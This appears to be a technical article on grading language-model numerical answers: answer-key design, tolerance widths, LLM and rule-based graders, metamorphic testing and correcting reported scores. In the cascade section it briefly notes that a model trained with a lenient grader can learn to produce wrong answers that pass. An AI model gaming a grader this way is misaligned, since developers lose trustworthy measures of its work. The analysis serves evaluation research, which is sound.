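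| Judge | Original solution | Only final answer altered | Answer altered throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93% | 18% | 25% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 98% | 34% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 90% | 71% | 62% |

The first two judges accepted more wrong answers when the altered number appeared throughout the solution, even though those solutions contained more errors. This suggests that they relied heavily on whether the final answer agreed with the reasoning. The smallest judge accepted most of the wrong answers in both cases.

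The judges don't seem to have applied a loose tolerance. If they had, they should have accepted small changes to the final answer much more often than large ones. But when only the final answer was wrong, each judge's acceptance rate varied by no more than ten percentage points with the size of the change.

The size of the error mattered much more when the wrong number appeared throughout the solution. Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of answers within 1% of the correct value, but only 26% of those more than twice the correct value. For V4-Flash, the rates were 34% and 9%. The surrounding calculations probably look more plausible when the change is small.

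These acceptance rates apply only to graders without a reference answer. A grader given a reference of 204 can see that 206 is wrong without checking the solution. The models in the Durham study stopped accepting most of the wrong answers once they had the correct solution, which suggests that a reference would have helped here too.

The metric that Taşaltı and colleagues audited compares the final answer with a reference before the judge sees the solution, so these altered answers would not normally reach the judge. The acceptance rates are more relevant to systems that ask a model whether a solution is correct without giving it a reference answer.

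## Writing an answer key that a grader can apply

Some of the disputed verdicts so far have no right resolution because the answer key is incomplete. A key that contains only "480 ohms", for example, doesn't determine whether 470 ohms is correct. The key's author has to decide that before grading starts.

Faulty keys can matter more than the width of the tolerance. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* found defective answer keys in 19 of the 67 templates used to generate AtmosSci-Bench, an earlier set of atmospheric science questions. Dropping those templates raised the scores of models that had to compute a number by 6 to 18 percentage points. On the full set, widening the tolerance from 5% to 20% had added only 2 to 3 points.

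*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts invalid questions into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as rejecting "4.00" when the key has "4". A fuller key that specifies whether the form of the number matters would prevent that last fault. *Benchmarking language models and agents for scientific reasoning in evolving materials laboratories* (2026) describes a benchmark with fuller keys, in which each entry lists the object measured, the reference, the accepted equivalents and the scoring policy. The developers removed two questions that didn't specify which object or quantity to use.

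### One complete entry

Consider a made-up question: "A sheet of coloured glass 2.00 cm thick lets through 40.0% of the light that enters it. What is its absorption coefficient?" The usual definition in physics is I = I₀e^(−αx), where I₀ is the intensity on entering and I is the intensity at depth x. This gives α = ln(2.5)/2.00 = 0.4581 cm⁻¹. Chemists often use a power of 10 instead of e, which gives 0.1990 cm⁻¹. A key containing only "0.458" leaves the grader to guess what to do with the second answer. A complete entry could look like this:

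| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Absorption coefficient of the glass, ignoring reflection |
| Value | 0.458145, stored unrounded |
| Unit | cm⁻¹; convert any other inverse length, and reject a number without a unit |
| Kind of tolerance | Relative to the reference |
| Width | 1%, which accepts 0.4536 to 0.4627 cm⁻¹ |
| Near zero | Always allow a deviation of at least 0.0005 cm⁻¹ |
| Convention | Natural logarithm; also accept the base-10 coefficient, 0.198970 cm⁻¹ within 1%, if the response shows that it uses that definition |
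| Freedom allowed | Any symbol, and any exact expression with the right value, such as ln(2.5)/2 cm⁻¹ |
| Form required | One value, with no ranges or lists of alternatives |

The near-zero rule has no effect here, because 1% of the reference is already 0.0046 cm⁻¹. The rule matters if the author reuses the entry for clear glass, where the coefficient is close to zero and a relative tolerance allows almost no error. The convention field follows Zhang and colleagues' ruling on logarithmic derivatives in PHYRD.

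Now take three candidate answers:

- **45.8 m⁻¹.** This converts to 0.458 cm⁻¹, which is 0.03% from the reference, so it passes.
- **0.199 cm⁻¹, "using I = I₀10^(−ax)".** The response states its definition, and the value is within 0.02% of the base-10 coefficient, so it passes. If neither the answer nor the working showed that definition, it would fail, since someone who pressed the wrong logarithm key would get the same number.
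- **0.45 cm⁻¹.** The response rounded ln 2.5 to 0.9 before dividing by 2. The error is 1.8%, so it fails. A grader that misread 1% as 0.01 cm⁻¹ would accept it, because the absolute error is only 0.008 cm⁻¹.

Other questions need different entries in the same fields. For an eigenvector, the key should allow any nonzero multiple. For a count of arrangements, it should set the tolerance to zero. For an asymptotic expression, it has to specify whether the answer must match under Θ or under ~. For a difference between two measurements, it has to specify which one to subtract.

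### Deriving the width from rounding

The 1% in the example comes from the size of the rounding errors and how strongly they affect the answer. The condition number measures the second part. For an answer y and an input x, it is

κ = |(x/y) · dy/dx|

which is the percentage change in y caused by a small change of 1% in x. With several inputs, each has its own value, and the largest serves as the condition number of the answer.

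For the glass, κ is 1 for the thickness. For the transmitted fraction T it is 1/|ln T|, or 1.09 when T is 0.400. A printed thickness of 2.00 cm can be off by 0.25% and a printed fraction of 40.0% by 0.125%, so together they can move the coefficient by

0.25% × 1 + 0.125% × 1.09 ≈ 0.39%

Rounding the final answer to 0.458 can add another 0.11%, for a total of 0.50%. A tolerance of 1% is twice that, which leaves some room for rounding in intermediate steps.

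Counting rounding in the inputs is reasonable even though the candidate and the key start from the same printed numbers. A solver also rounds intermediate results and looks up constants, and the resulting errors affect the answer in the same way. Rejecting an answer over a difference too small for the data to resolve also makes little sense.

The same formula can have a much larger condition number. If the glass lets through 99.0% of the light, κ for the transmitted fraction is about 100. Rounding that fraction to the nearest 0.1 percentage points can change the coefficient by 5%, so a 1% tolerance would be too strict. The minimum tolerance of 0.0005 cm⁻¹ covers this case because it is about 10% of the coefficient, which is about 0.005 cm⁻¹.

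Radioactive decay is another example. The fraction of a sample that remains after time t is exp(−λt), where λ is the decay constant, and κ with respect to λ is λt. If λt = 10, increasing λ by 0.05% changes λt to 10.005 and reduces the remaining fraction from 4.540 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.517 × 10⁻⁵, a change of 0.5%. At λt = 0.1, the same 0.05% increase changes the answer by only 0.005%.

A looked-up constant can have a larger effect. Iodine-131 has a half-life of 8.02 days, so λt reaches 10 after about 116 days. A solver who rounds the half-life to 8.0 days changes λ by 0.25% and the answer by 2.5%. The key's author can avoid this by stating the half-life in the question.

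### MedPhysBench's tolerances

*MedPhysBench* derives its tolerances by simulating small changes to the inputs. The benchmark has ten generators, which are programs that write calculation questions at three levels of difficulty. For each generator and level, the procedure was:

1. Take 300 questions and multiply every decimal input by a random factor within ±0.05%, leaving whole numbers and tables unchanged.
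2. Repeat this 20 times for each question and record the largest change in the answer.
3. Take the 99th percentile of these changes across the 300 questions.
4. Add the error from rounding the final answer to the requested precision.
5. Choose the smallest of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% that covers the sum.

Each generator has one tolerance, based on its most sensitive level. Seven of the ten use 1%. The table shows one of those seven and the three exceptions.

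| Calculation | Change from inputs | Final rounding | Sum | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrating a treatment beam | 0.252% | 0.05% | 0.302% | 0.5% |
| Machine setting for a treatment field | 0.310% | 0.50% | 0.810% | 1% |
| Radioactive decay | 0.817% | 0.50% | 1.317% | 2% |
| Dose from a source inside the body | 0.168% | 0.50% | 0.668% | 2% |

The decay tolerance comes from questions that give two activities and ask how much time has passed, not from long decays like the example with λt = 10. For these questions, κ is 1/|ln(A/A₀)|, the same formula as for the glass. If the activity has fallen by 5%, κ is about 19.5, so changing one activity by 0.05% moves the answer by almost 1%. The 2% tolerance also applies to the generator's less sensitive questions, where it is looser than necessary.

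For the dose from a source inside the body, the procedure gave a tolerance of 1%, but the benchmark uses 2% because solvers of the hardest questions have to calculate and round several distances, which the procedure doesn't simulate. In 10,000 test questions, rounding the distances changed the dose by up to 1.0%. The benchmark's developer checked the effect of such rounding only for this calculation, so rounding in the others could also exceed what the procedure allows for.

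### Mistakes smaller than the tolerance

A tolerance that accepts normal rounding also accepts some real mistakes. *MedPhysBench* includes 97 named mistakes that a physicist could make, such as leaving out a correction or using the wrong unit. The developer tested 180 combinations of mistake and level, applying each mistake to 500 questions at every level where it could occur, and counted how often the rule-based checker rejected the result. The checker rejected 71% to 100% of the wrong answers when the typical error was at least twice the tolerance, but at most 48% when the typical error was smaller than the tolerance.

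The checker never caught two of these mistakes in beam calibration. One is omitting the polarity correction, which accounts for a radiation detector reading slightly differently when its voltage is reversed. The other is omitting the calibration factor of the electrometer, which measures the detector's charge. In one published question, the readings are 15.202 and 15.270 nanocoulombs, so the polarity correction is their mean divided by the first reading, or 1.0022. The electrometer factor is 0.9984. Omitting either changes the dose by about 0.2%, which is within the 0.5% tolerance. Omitting both changes it by only 0.06%, because the errors partly cancel.

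Narrowing the tolerance wouldn't solve this, because the allowance for rounding is already 0.3%. If the correction matters, the question should ask for it as a separate answer with its own tolerance.

A relative tolerance is also weak when every plausible answer is nearly the same. In *MedPhysBench*, giving one fixed number for all of the hardest beam-calibration questions would get 29% of them right, compared with at most 8% in any other group. *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026) describes PowerCodeBench, which has the same weakness. Its rule-based checker combines a relative tolerance of 1% with an absolute tolerance of 0.001. Two of its sample questions ask for the lowest voltage in different electricity grids, as a fraction of the normal voltage. The answers are 0.9861 and 0.9820, so either would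 pass as the answer to the other question. A relative tolerance on the drop from normal voltage would separate them, since the drops are 1.39% and 1.80%.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether programs that produced an accepted number had performed the requested analysis. They compared two ways of helping models write the programs, using cases where both produced an accepted number. The programs had performed the requested analysis in 88% of cases with targeted documentation and repair, compared with 66% with ordinary error feedback.

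### Ambiguous wording and shortcuts

An author can also test each question before using it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, wrote mechanics problems with several numerical answers each and graded them with a rule-based checker. They kept a problem in their harder set only if it passed a series of tests, including these:

- Two independent solution methods agree on every numerical answer to one part in a million.
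- If the answer includes a category, such as how a strip buckles, the ratio that determines the category is at least 5% from the point where it would change.
- Every textbook shortcut they had listed gets at least one numerical answer wrong by more than 10%.
- Every alternative reading of the wording gives answers that agree to within a third of the tolerance.
- The condition number of every answer is at most 50.

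The tolerance is the larger of 1% and 0.1% times the condition number κ, and it never exceeds 5%. In the decay example, κ = 10, so the tolerance is 1%, twice the effect of a 0.05% change in λ. Some quantities that can be close to zero also have a minimum absolute tolerance.

The shortcut test works partly because each problem has several answers. In one problem about a curved strip, a simplified calculation gets the critical force right to within 0.3% but gets the bending moment at the clamp wrong by 68%, so a grader whose key contained only the force would accept the shortcut.

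The glass question would fail the test for alternative readings because its two definitions give 0.458 and 0.199. The best fix is to state the definition in the question, so that the key needs only one accepted value. For problems that pass, choosing the other reading uses up at most a third of the tolerance and leaves the rest for rounding.

This test covers only the readings the writers think of. *MedPhysBench* used a second program to check its questions and found five that allowed more than one defensible method. The developer rewrote them. But both programs followed the same specification, so they missed two problems in questions about radiation shielding.

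One problem was that the questions didn't give a "use factor" for radiation scattered by the patient. The use factor is the share of the machine's workload for which the beam points in a given direction, and the key used a value of 1. The questions are based on a professional report whose worked examples use 1/4 at a scattering angle of 30°, which makes the wall 4.8% to 27.9% thinner. The other problem was that the questions and the report gave different rules for combining two wall thicknesses.

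The four best models had nine answers marked incorrect, and four of those followed the report on these two points. Widening the tolerance would have been a poor remedy because it would have had to rise from 1% to about 28%. The developer kept the original grading, published the effect of accepting the report's methods, and plans to correct the questions in the next version.

### How results change with the width

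Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested how the tolerance affects a ranking. Twelve models answered 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. The LLM grader, phi4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), graded each model's answers to 344 of the questions, and string matching graded the answers to the other 62, which were yes-or-no questions. Pall ran the LLM grader on the same answers with three prompts. One required an exact numerical match, one allowed rounding within 0.1%, and one allowed rounding within 1%. The table shows four of the models, with their ranks in brackets.

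| Model | Exact | Within 0.1% | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96.80% (1) | 95.81% (1) | 93.10% (6) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 95.57% (2) | 94.58% (4) | 92.36% (7) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 94.33% (3) | 93.60% (5) | 88.67% (10) |
| Mistral-7B | 89.41% (6) | 88.92% (9) | 91.38% (8) |

DeepSeek-R1-Distill fell from second to fourth to seventh place as the rounding clause became looser. Its score fell by only 3.2 points, but it had shared second place with four other models, so a small drop was enough to lower its rank by several places.

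A looser tolerance can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it should not lower any score. Yet 11 of the 12 models scored lower with a 1% tolerance than with an exact match, so the grader didn't apply the tolerance as a numerical test. Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt fits the data better than sensitivity to the tolerance, which is Pall's interpretation. Only 92 of the questions were numerical reasoning tasks, so the rounding clause should not have affected most of the others.

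A single tolerance clause for the whole benchmark also fits these questions poorly. Rounding within 1% is reasonable for a calculated dividend, but it would accept an answer of 364 days for a legal deadline of 365. The prompt also tells the grader to reject a "wrong threshold", and doesn't specify which instruction takes priority. Setting a tolerance for each question would avoid the conflict.

The ranking was much more stable in *CAUSALVERIFY* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026), where seven models wrote programs to estimate the effect of a treatment or event from data. The benchmark gave each model 100 tasks and used arithmetic to compare its estimates with reference estimates. The ranking was the same at tolerances of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, although the top model's score rose from 72% to 88% and the bottom model's from 9% to 14%. These tolerances are very loose, and even an estimate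 of zero passes at 100%.

Widening the tolerance from 10% to 100% changed only 56 of the 700 verdicts from fail to pass. Most verdicts couldn't change. 274 attempts produced no working program and 26 more produced no usable estimate, so they failed at any tolerance, and 310 were already within 10%.

The models in *CAUSALVERIFY* were also further apart. Neighbouring models differed by at least three points at every tolerance, while the top eight models in Pall's exact-match results were within 2.7 points of each other. A few changed verdicts from any kind of grader could reorder models that close together.

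The two studies differ both in how they applied the tolerance and in how close the models' scores were, and the data can't fully separate these effects. The gaps between models can explain why some ranks changed but not why almost every score fell under a looser rule, which must be due to the LLM grader. Yang and Wang, again using a rule-based checker, also found that no two models changed places when they multiplied their tolerances by up to five. Checking the numerical answers in Pall's study against the three tolerances by arithmetic would show how much of the reordering remains without the LLM grader.

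## Adding calculation to the grader, and testing it

A precise answer key helps only if the grader applies it correctly, and the LLM grader in Pall's study did not. Developers have tried combining language models with rules, letting them run code, and training them to reason before giving a verdict. Each of these designs reduces errors without eliminating them, so anyone who reports a score also needs to know how often the grader is wrong.

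### Rules first, then a language model

In a cascade, a rule-based checker grades every answer, and a language model reviews the answers the checker rejects. How much the review helps depends on how many of those rejections are mistakes. Xu and colleagues estimated this for Prime Verifier using more than 250,000 mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered each problem four times, and Prime Verifier rejected about 226,000 of the boxed answers. Two other language models agreed that about 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct.

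The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one that was wrong. This check covered only answers that both models had accepted. If the models also rejected some correct answers, the true share is higher than 38.5%.

These rejections waste training data, because a group of responses that all get a reward of 0 has no effect on the model. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct response for about 50% of the questions, but regrading with language models lowered this to 35%. The model had therefore answered about 15% of the questions correctly at least once without learning from those answers.

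To recover such answers, Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter LLM grader, on 159,000 examples. It works with Prime Verifier as follows:

1. Prime Verifier compares the boxed answer with the reference answer. If it accepts the answer, the reward is 1.
2. If it rejects the answer, TinyV receives the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer.
3. TinyV replies "True" or "False", and "True" changes the reward from 0 to 1.

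This added only 6% to the training time. The table shows how two models scored after training on 5,000 questions with each kind of reward.

| Model | Reward from | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prime Verifier | 58.64% | 72.40% | 44.58% | 31.65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prime Verifier and TinyV | 68.68% | 73.40% | 43.37% | 32.40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Prime Verifier | 62.65% | 79.80% | 48.19% | 38.04% |
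| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Prime Verifier and TinyV | 69.08% | 80.80% | 53.01% | 37.00% |

The clear gains are on HardVerify-Math, which consists of 250 questions on which Prime Verifier had rejected a correct answer. The differences on the other tests are small and mixed. Judging by the percentages, the AMC test had 83 questions, so the first model's loss there is one question. The researchers chose training questions that had produced false negatives, so TinyV would probably help less on an ordinary training set. On the other hand, Prime Verifier graded the last three tests, and it may have rejected correct answers in forms that TinyV had rewarded.

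*Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* uses a more expensive cascade to calculate benchmark scores. Fifteen models answered 133 research-level problems, once with access to the computer algebra system SageMath and once without, which gave 3,990 answers. SymPy first compared each answer with the reference. Three large models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then graded the answers it rejected, and their majority verdict decided the grade. People also inspected 30% of the rejected answers, and the researchers treated the human labels as correct.

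SymPy accepted 39.2% of the answers. The three LLM graders overturned 747 (30.8%) of its rejections, mostly because the answer was equivalent to the reference but in a different form. About a third of the answers finally marked correct therefore depended on the LLM graders. This share ranged from 23% to 44% for individual models, so the researchers warn against relying on small differences between models.

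All three graders agreed on 97.2% of the answers they reviewed. Their verdicts are therefore consistent, but the graders used the same prompt and could make the same mistakes. They were also among the fifteen models tested, so each graded some of its own answers.

Neither cascade can remove a false positive, because the language model never sees an answer that the rules have accepted. Suppose the rules accept a share a₁ of correct answers and b₁ of wrong ones, and the LLM grader accepts shares a₂ and b₂ of the correct and wrong answers it reviews. The cascade then accepts

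- a₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂ of the correct answers
- b₁ + (1 − b₁)b₂ of the wrong answers

When an LLM grader reviews only the answers the rules reject, neither the share of correct answers accepted nor the share of wrong answers accepted can be lower than with the rules alone. Suppose the rules accept 86% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, and the LLM grader accepts 85% of the correct answers it reviews and 5% of the wrong ones. False negatives fall from 14% to about 2%, but false positives rise from 1% to about 6%. This may be a bad trade in reinforcement learning, because the model being trained can learn to produce the wrong answers that pass. A developer who wants fewer false positives has to review accepted answers too, or at least the kinds the rules handle poorly.

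### A grader that runs code

Feng and colleagues' grader, CoSineVerifier, can call a Python interpreter and a unit converter. The model first decides whether it needs a tool. If it does, it writes the code or conversion request, a separate program runs it and returns the result, and the model then gives its verdict.

In one published case, the question asks how long a block takes to slide down a moving wedge. The candidate answer is 8√(5 + 2.5√3)/5, and the reference is √(1604(2 + √3)/505) seconds. The expressions look similar enough that a model might try to transform one into the other. CoSineVerifier instead evaluated both in Python, got 4.89 and 3.44, and rejected the answer.

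To teach the model to use the tools well, Feng and colleagues first trained it on examples of successful tool calls and then used reinforcement learning on harder cases. The reward was 1 point for a correct verdict and −0.5 for a wrong one, plus 0.5 if the model called a tool. Its accuracy when it used a tool rose from 76.9% before reinforcement learning to 90.0% afterwards. The table compares its overall accuracy with that of other graders.

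| Grader | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-Bench | Average tokens per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model it started from | 94.7% | 84.1% | 82.4% | 870 |
| CoSineVerifier-4B, no tools or reasoning | 95.7% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 1 |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% | 95 |
| OpenAI o3 | 96.1% | 88.7% | 87.5% | 207 |

The version with tools was the most accurate on all three tests and needed fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than o3. It scored 6.5 points higher than the version without tools on VerifyBench-Hard, but not all of that gain comes from calculation. The tool version could also reason before its verdict, started from a different Qwen3 model and had an extra stage of training.

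The grader's 10% error rate on cases where it used a tool is still considerable. One cause is entering the wrong number, as when it dropped the minus sign from −7.00 kJ/mol. In another case, it used Python to compare two RNA sequences but swapped the labels for the reference and the candidate. The swap didn't affect the equality test, but in a calculation of relative error it would put the wrong value in the denominator.

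Running code also doesn't correct a bad grading rule. Under the prompt's rules, two numbers match if they agree after rounding to two decimal places. An answer of 0.0018 is therefore correct when the reference is 0.0012, since both round to 0.00, and checking this in Python gives the same result. The grader is also instructed to ignore the domain of an expression, so it would accept x for √(x²) even if x can be negative.

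One improvement would be to have the language model only extract the candidate answer and convert it to the key's unit, and have a fixed program apply the key's tolerance and return the verdict. The model could still extract the wrong number, but it could no longer calculate an error of 2.08% and accept it under a 2% limit.

### A grader that reasons before its verdict

Many specialised graders reply with a single word. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained graders to write a short line of reasoning before their verdict. The researchers had larger models write sample explanations, kept the concise ones, and used them to train two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct verdicts and penalised long explanations.

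They tested the graders on 2,500 cases, 500 each from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science. In each subject, 350 cases were ordinary responses from language models and 150 were reference answers that language models had rewritten, for example by factoring a formula. The researchers favoured cases on which other models disagreed, and experts provided the labels.

| Grader | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | General | All |
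|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 87.6% | 79.6% | 80.6% | 94.4% | 89.2% | 86.28% |
| GPT-5 | 82.6% | 74.6% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 90.4% | 84.92% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 77.4% | 67.6% | 81.6% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 78.00% |

The overall gap between SCI-Verifier and GPT-5 is 34 cases, small enough to be due to chance. SCI-Verifier also had an advantage because its training examples came from the same process as the test. It was still wrong on one in five physics cases, and it was clearly worse than GPT-5 in chemistry.

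The rewritten answers were much harder to grade than the ordinary ones. GPT-5 graded fewer than half of them correctly in mathematics and physics. If the mathematics result covers the benchmark's own 150 rewritten answers, GPT-5 must have graded about 97% of the ordinary mathematics responses correctly to reach 82.6% overall. So a grader can look reliable on typical answers and still misjudge most unusual ones.

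SCI-Verifier was less accurate when Zheng and colleagues trained it on the same data without reasoning. But when Xu and colleagues trained a version of TinyV that wrote an analysis first, models trained with it did about as well as those trained with the original, and training took 54 hours instead of 19. The results probably differ because the graders check different kinds of answers. Many of Prime Verifier's mistakes involve wording and formatting, which a grader can recognise immediately, while checking a factored formula takes several steps.

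Training also made the grader less sensitive to its prompt. Replacing the prompt lowered SCI-Verifier-8B's accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard from 90.3% to 89.7%. The same change lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a larger general-purpose model, from 88.7% to 75.4%.

This sensitivity makes it hard to compare graders across papers. Feng and colleagues' SCI-Bench appears to be the same set of 2,500 cases, and CoSineVerifier scored 89.7% to SCI-Verifier's 86.28%. But Qwen3-4B, which both papers tested, scored 82.0% in one and 74.4% in the other. A difference in set-up that changes one model's accuracy by more than seven points could easily explain the three-point gap between the two graders.

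### Answers whose status is known by construction

A developer can test a grader without labelling any answers by changing a reference answer in a known way and giving the result to the grader. If the reference is `\frac{1}{2}`, rejecting `\dfrac{1}{2}` is a false negative, because the two differ only in print size. If the reference is 12, accepting 13 is a false positive. Software testers call this metamorphic testing.

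In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) used it to audit four rule-based checkers. The audit, from September 2026, started with 4,990 reference answers. About 3,000 came from mathematics datasets, and Xin generated the other 2,000, partly because the datasets contained very few sets and intervals. Xin applied 43 transformations to the answers. Some kept the meaning, such as adding a space, and some changed it, such as adding one to a number. Others, such as adding a unit or putting the answer in a box, produced answers that a checker might or might not be designed to handle. The four checkers returned 307,420 verdicts, with crashes and timeouts counted as a separate kind of outcome.

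The table shows the results for answers that were equivalent by construction, leaving out the kinds that a checker wasn't designed to handle.

| Checker | Accepted | No verdict | Share of failures from whitespace and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 0% | 50.3% |
| Exact string, then numerical test, then SymPy | 87.3% | 12.7% | 17.5% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 0% | 93.0% |
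| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 0% | 74.1% |

The SymPy-based checker accepted every equivalent answer for which it returned a result. Its failures were all crashes, timeouts or parsing errors, which a developer would fix differently from wrong rejections. But if the surrounding code marks an answer incorrect whenever the checker crashes, a crash has the same effect on the score as a wrong rejection.

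Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a spread on identical inputs, but the excluded inputs differ between checkers. The string normaliser's figure leaves out 2,696 rewritten sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejected. Including them lowers its acceptance rate to about 87%, about the same as the SymPy-based checker's. The same adjustment lowers the rate for Math-Verify's plain-expression setting to about 42%. Leaving out the generated reference answers also reverses the order of the top two, with the SymPy-based checker at 88.3% and the normaliser at 87.8%.

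Whitespace and punctuation caused most of the failures. By default, Math-Verify accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a new line. Xin concludes that the main problem is cleaning up strings, not parsing difficult mathematics. Trimming these characters before the comparison is an easy improvement.

However, the 93.0% figure depends heavily on the mix of tests. Half of the equivalent answers tested whitespace or punctuation, and Math-Verify's default setting rejected 37.2% of those. It also rejected 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but there were only 634 of them. On a benchmark where many answers are sets, parsing would matter much more. Stray full stops are probably rarer in practice, because models usually put the answer in a box and the full stop after it.

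The wrong answers exposed a more serious fault in the SymPy-based checker. It rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers for references below 10,000, but accepted all 206 for references of 10,000 or more. Its numerical test allows a relative error of 10⁻⁴, which is an absolute error of 1 when the reference is 10,000. Its overall false-positive rate on these tests was 16.0%, which doesn't show that every false positive had a reference of 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

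Settings can matter as much as the choice of checker. The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the equivalent answers. Among the checkers that returned a verdict, acceptance rates for numbers in scientific notation ranged from 0% to 100%. Xin recommends that published scores include the checker's name, version and settings.

### The same test for an LLM grader

Xin didn't test any LLM graders, but the method would work for them if each test case included both the question and the key. Xin's transformations need only the reference answer, but the right verdict on many of the mistakes covered so far depends on the question or the key. The table gives some made-up cases.

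| Question or key specifies | Reference | Candidate | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of growth (Θ) | 2n ln n | 2n log₂ n | Accept |
| Leading-order approximation (~) | 2n ln n | 2n log₂ n | Reject |
| Leading-order approximation (~) | 2n ln n | (2 ln 2) n log₂ n | Accept |
| Order of growth (Θ) | n^(log₂ 3) | n^(ln 3) | Reject |
| Order of growth (Θ) | n^(log₂ 3) | n^(ln 3/ln 2) | Accept |
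| Within 2% | 480 ohms | 488 ohms | Accept |
| Within 2 ohms | 480 ohms | 488 ohms | Reject |
| Within 2% | 480 ohms | 489.5 ohms | Accept |
| Within 2% | 480 ohms | 489.7 ohms | Reject |

The first two rows have the same reference and candidate and differ only in the required relation, so a grader that treats every swap of ln and log alike fails one of them. The two rows with 488 ohms differ only in whether the tolerance is relative or absolute, so a grader that treats both kinds of tolerance alike also fails one.

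Numerical cases can also show why a grader fails. A developer could fix the reference answer at 480 ohms and the tolerance at 2%, then test answers with errors of many sizes. A grader that applies the rule correctly accepts errors up to 9.6 ohms and rejects larger ones. A grader that treats 2% as 2 ohms rejects errors above 2 ohms. If a grader estimates closeness without calculating, its acceptance rate probably falls gradually as the error grows. The pattern over many verdicts can reveal these mistakes even when each verdict is a single word.

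An LLM grader may give different verdicts on the same case, so each case needs several runs. Replies without a readable verdict should be counted separately, as crashes were in Xin's audit. The number of different cases also matters, because if a grader makes no mistakes on 300 independent cases of one kind, its true error rate on such cases could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

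This kind of test shows what a grader gets wrong, but not how often the problem comes up. If a grader fails half of the ln and log cases and a benchmark has two such questions, the effect on the score is tiny. To estimate the effect, a developer needs a random sample of real answers labeled by people.

### Correcting a reported score

With error rates from such a sample, a developer can estimate the true score from the reported one. Let

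- θ be the true share of correct answers
- p be the share that the grader accepts
- q₁ be the share of correct answers that it accepts (its sensitivity)
- q₀ be the share of wrong answers that it rejects (its specificity)

The accepted answers are the correct ones that the grader recognised plus the wrong ones that it missed:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms with θ gives p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀), and solving for θ gives

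θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

Suppose a grader accepts 80% of a model's answers, and it accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 98% of wrong ones. Then

θ = (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.78 / 0.93 ≈ 83.9%

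As a check, if 839 of 1,000 answers are correct and 161 are wrong, the grader accepts about 797 of the correct answers and 3 of the wrong ones, or about 800 in total.

The same grader overestimates the scores of weak models. If only 10% of a model's answers are correct, the reported score is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.3%. The two kinds of error cancel when the true score is (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), which is about 29% for this grader. Above that point, false negatives outnumber false positives and the reported score is too low.

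If the error rates are the same for every model, the correction never changes a ranking. Each reported gap is the true gap multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1, so a true difference of 10 points appears as 9.3 points in this example.

The corrected score is less certain than the reported one because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate formula for its variance:

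[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where n is the number of graded answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that people labelled to measure the error rates. With n = 1,000, m₀ = 100 and m₁ = 200, the 95% interval for the example is about 80.0% to 87.7%. The labelled correct answers contribute about as much uncertainty as the 1,000 graded ones, and the labelled wrong answers contribute almost none. For a strong model it is therefore better to label more correct answers. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few of each kind first and then using the results to divide the remaining effort.

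### When the correction fails

The formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. When J is close to 0, a small error in the estimated rates changes the corrected score a lot. At J = 0, the reported score contains no information about the true score.

The formula can also give impossible results. If the grader in the example reported a score of 96%, the corrected score would be 101%. That would mean either that the error rates were slightly wrong for that model or that chance had raised the reported score. A reported rate of zero is worse, because the formula then gives zero or less no matter how many cases the grader missed. *Catching One in Five (2026)* describes an LLM judge that caught about a fifth of known fault patterns in transaction software but reported no faults in one batch. Only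 human labels could show how many faults that batch contained.

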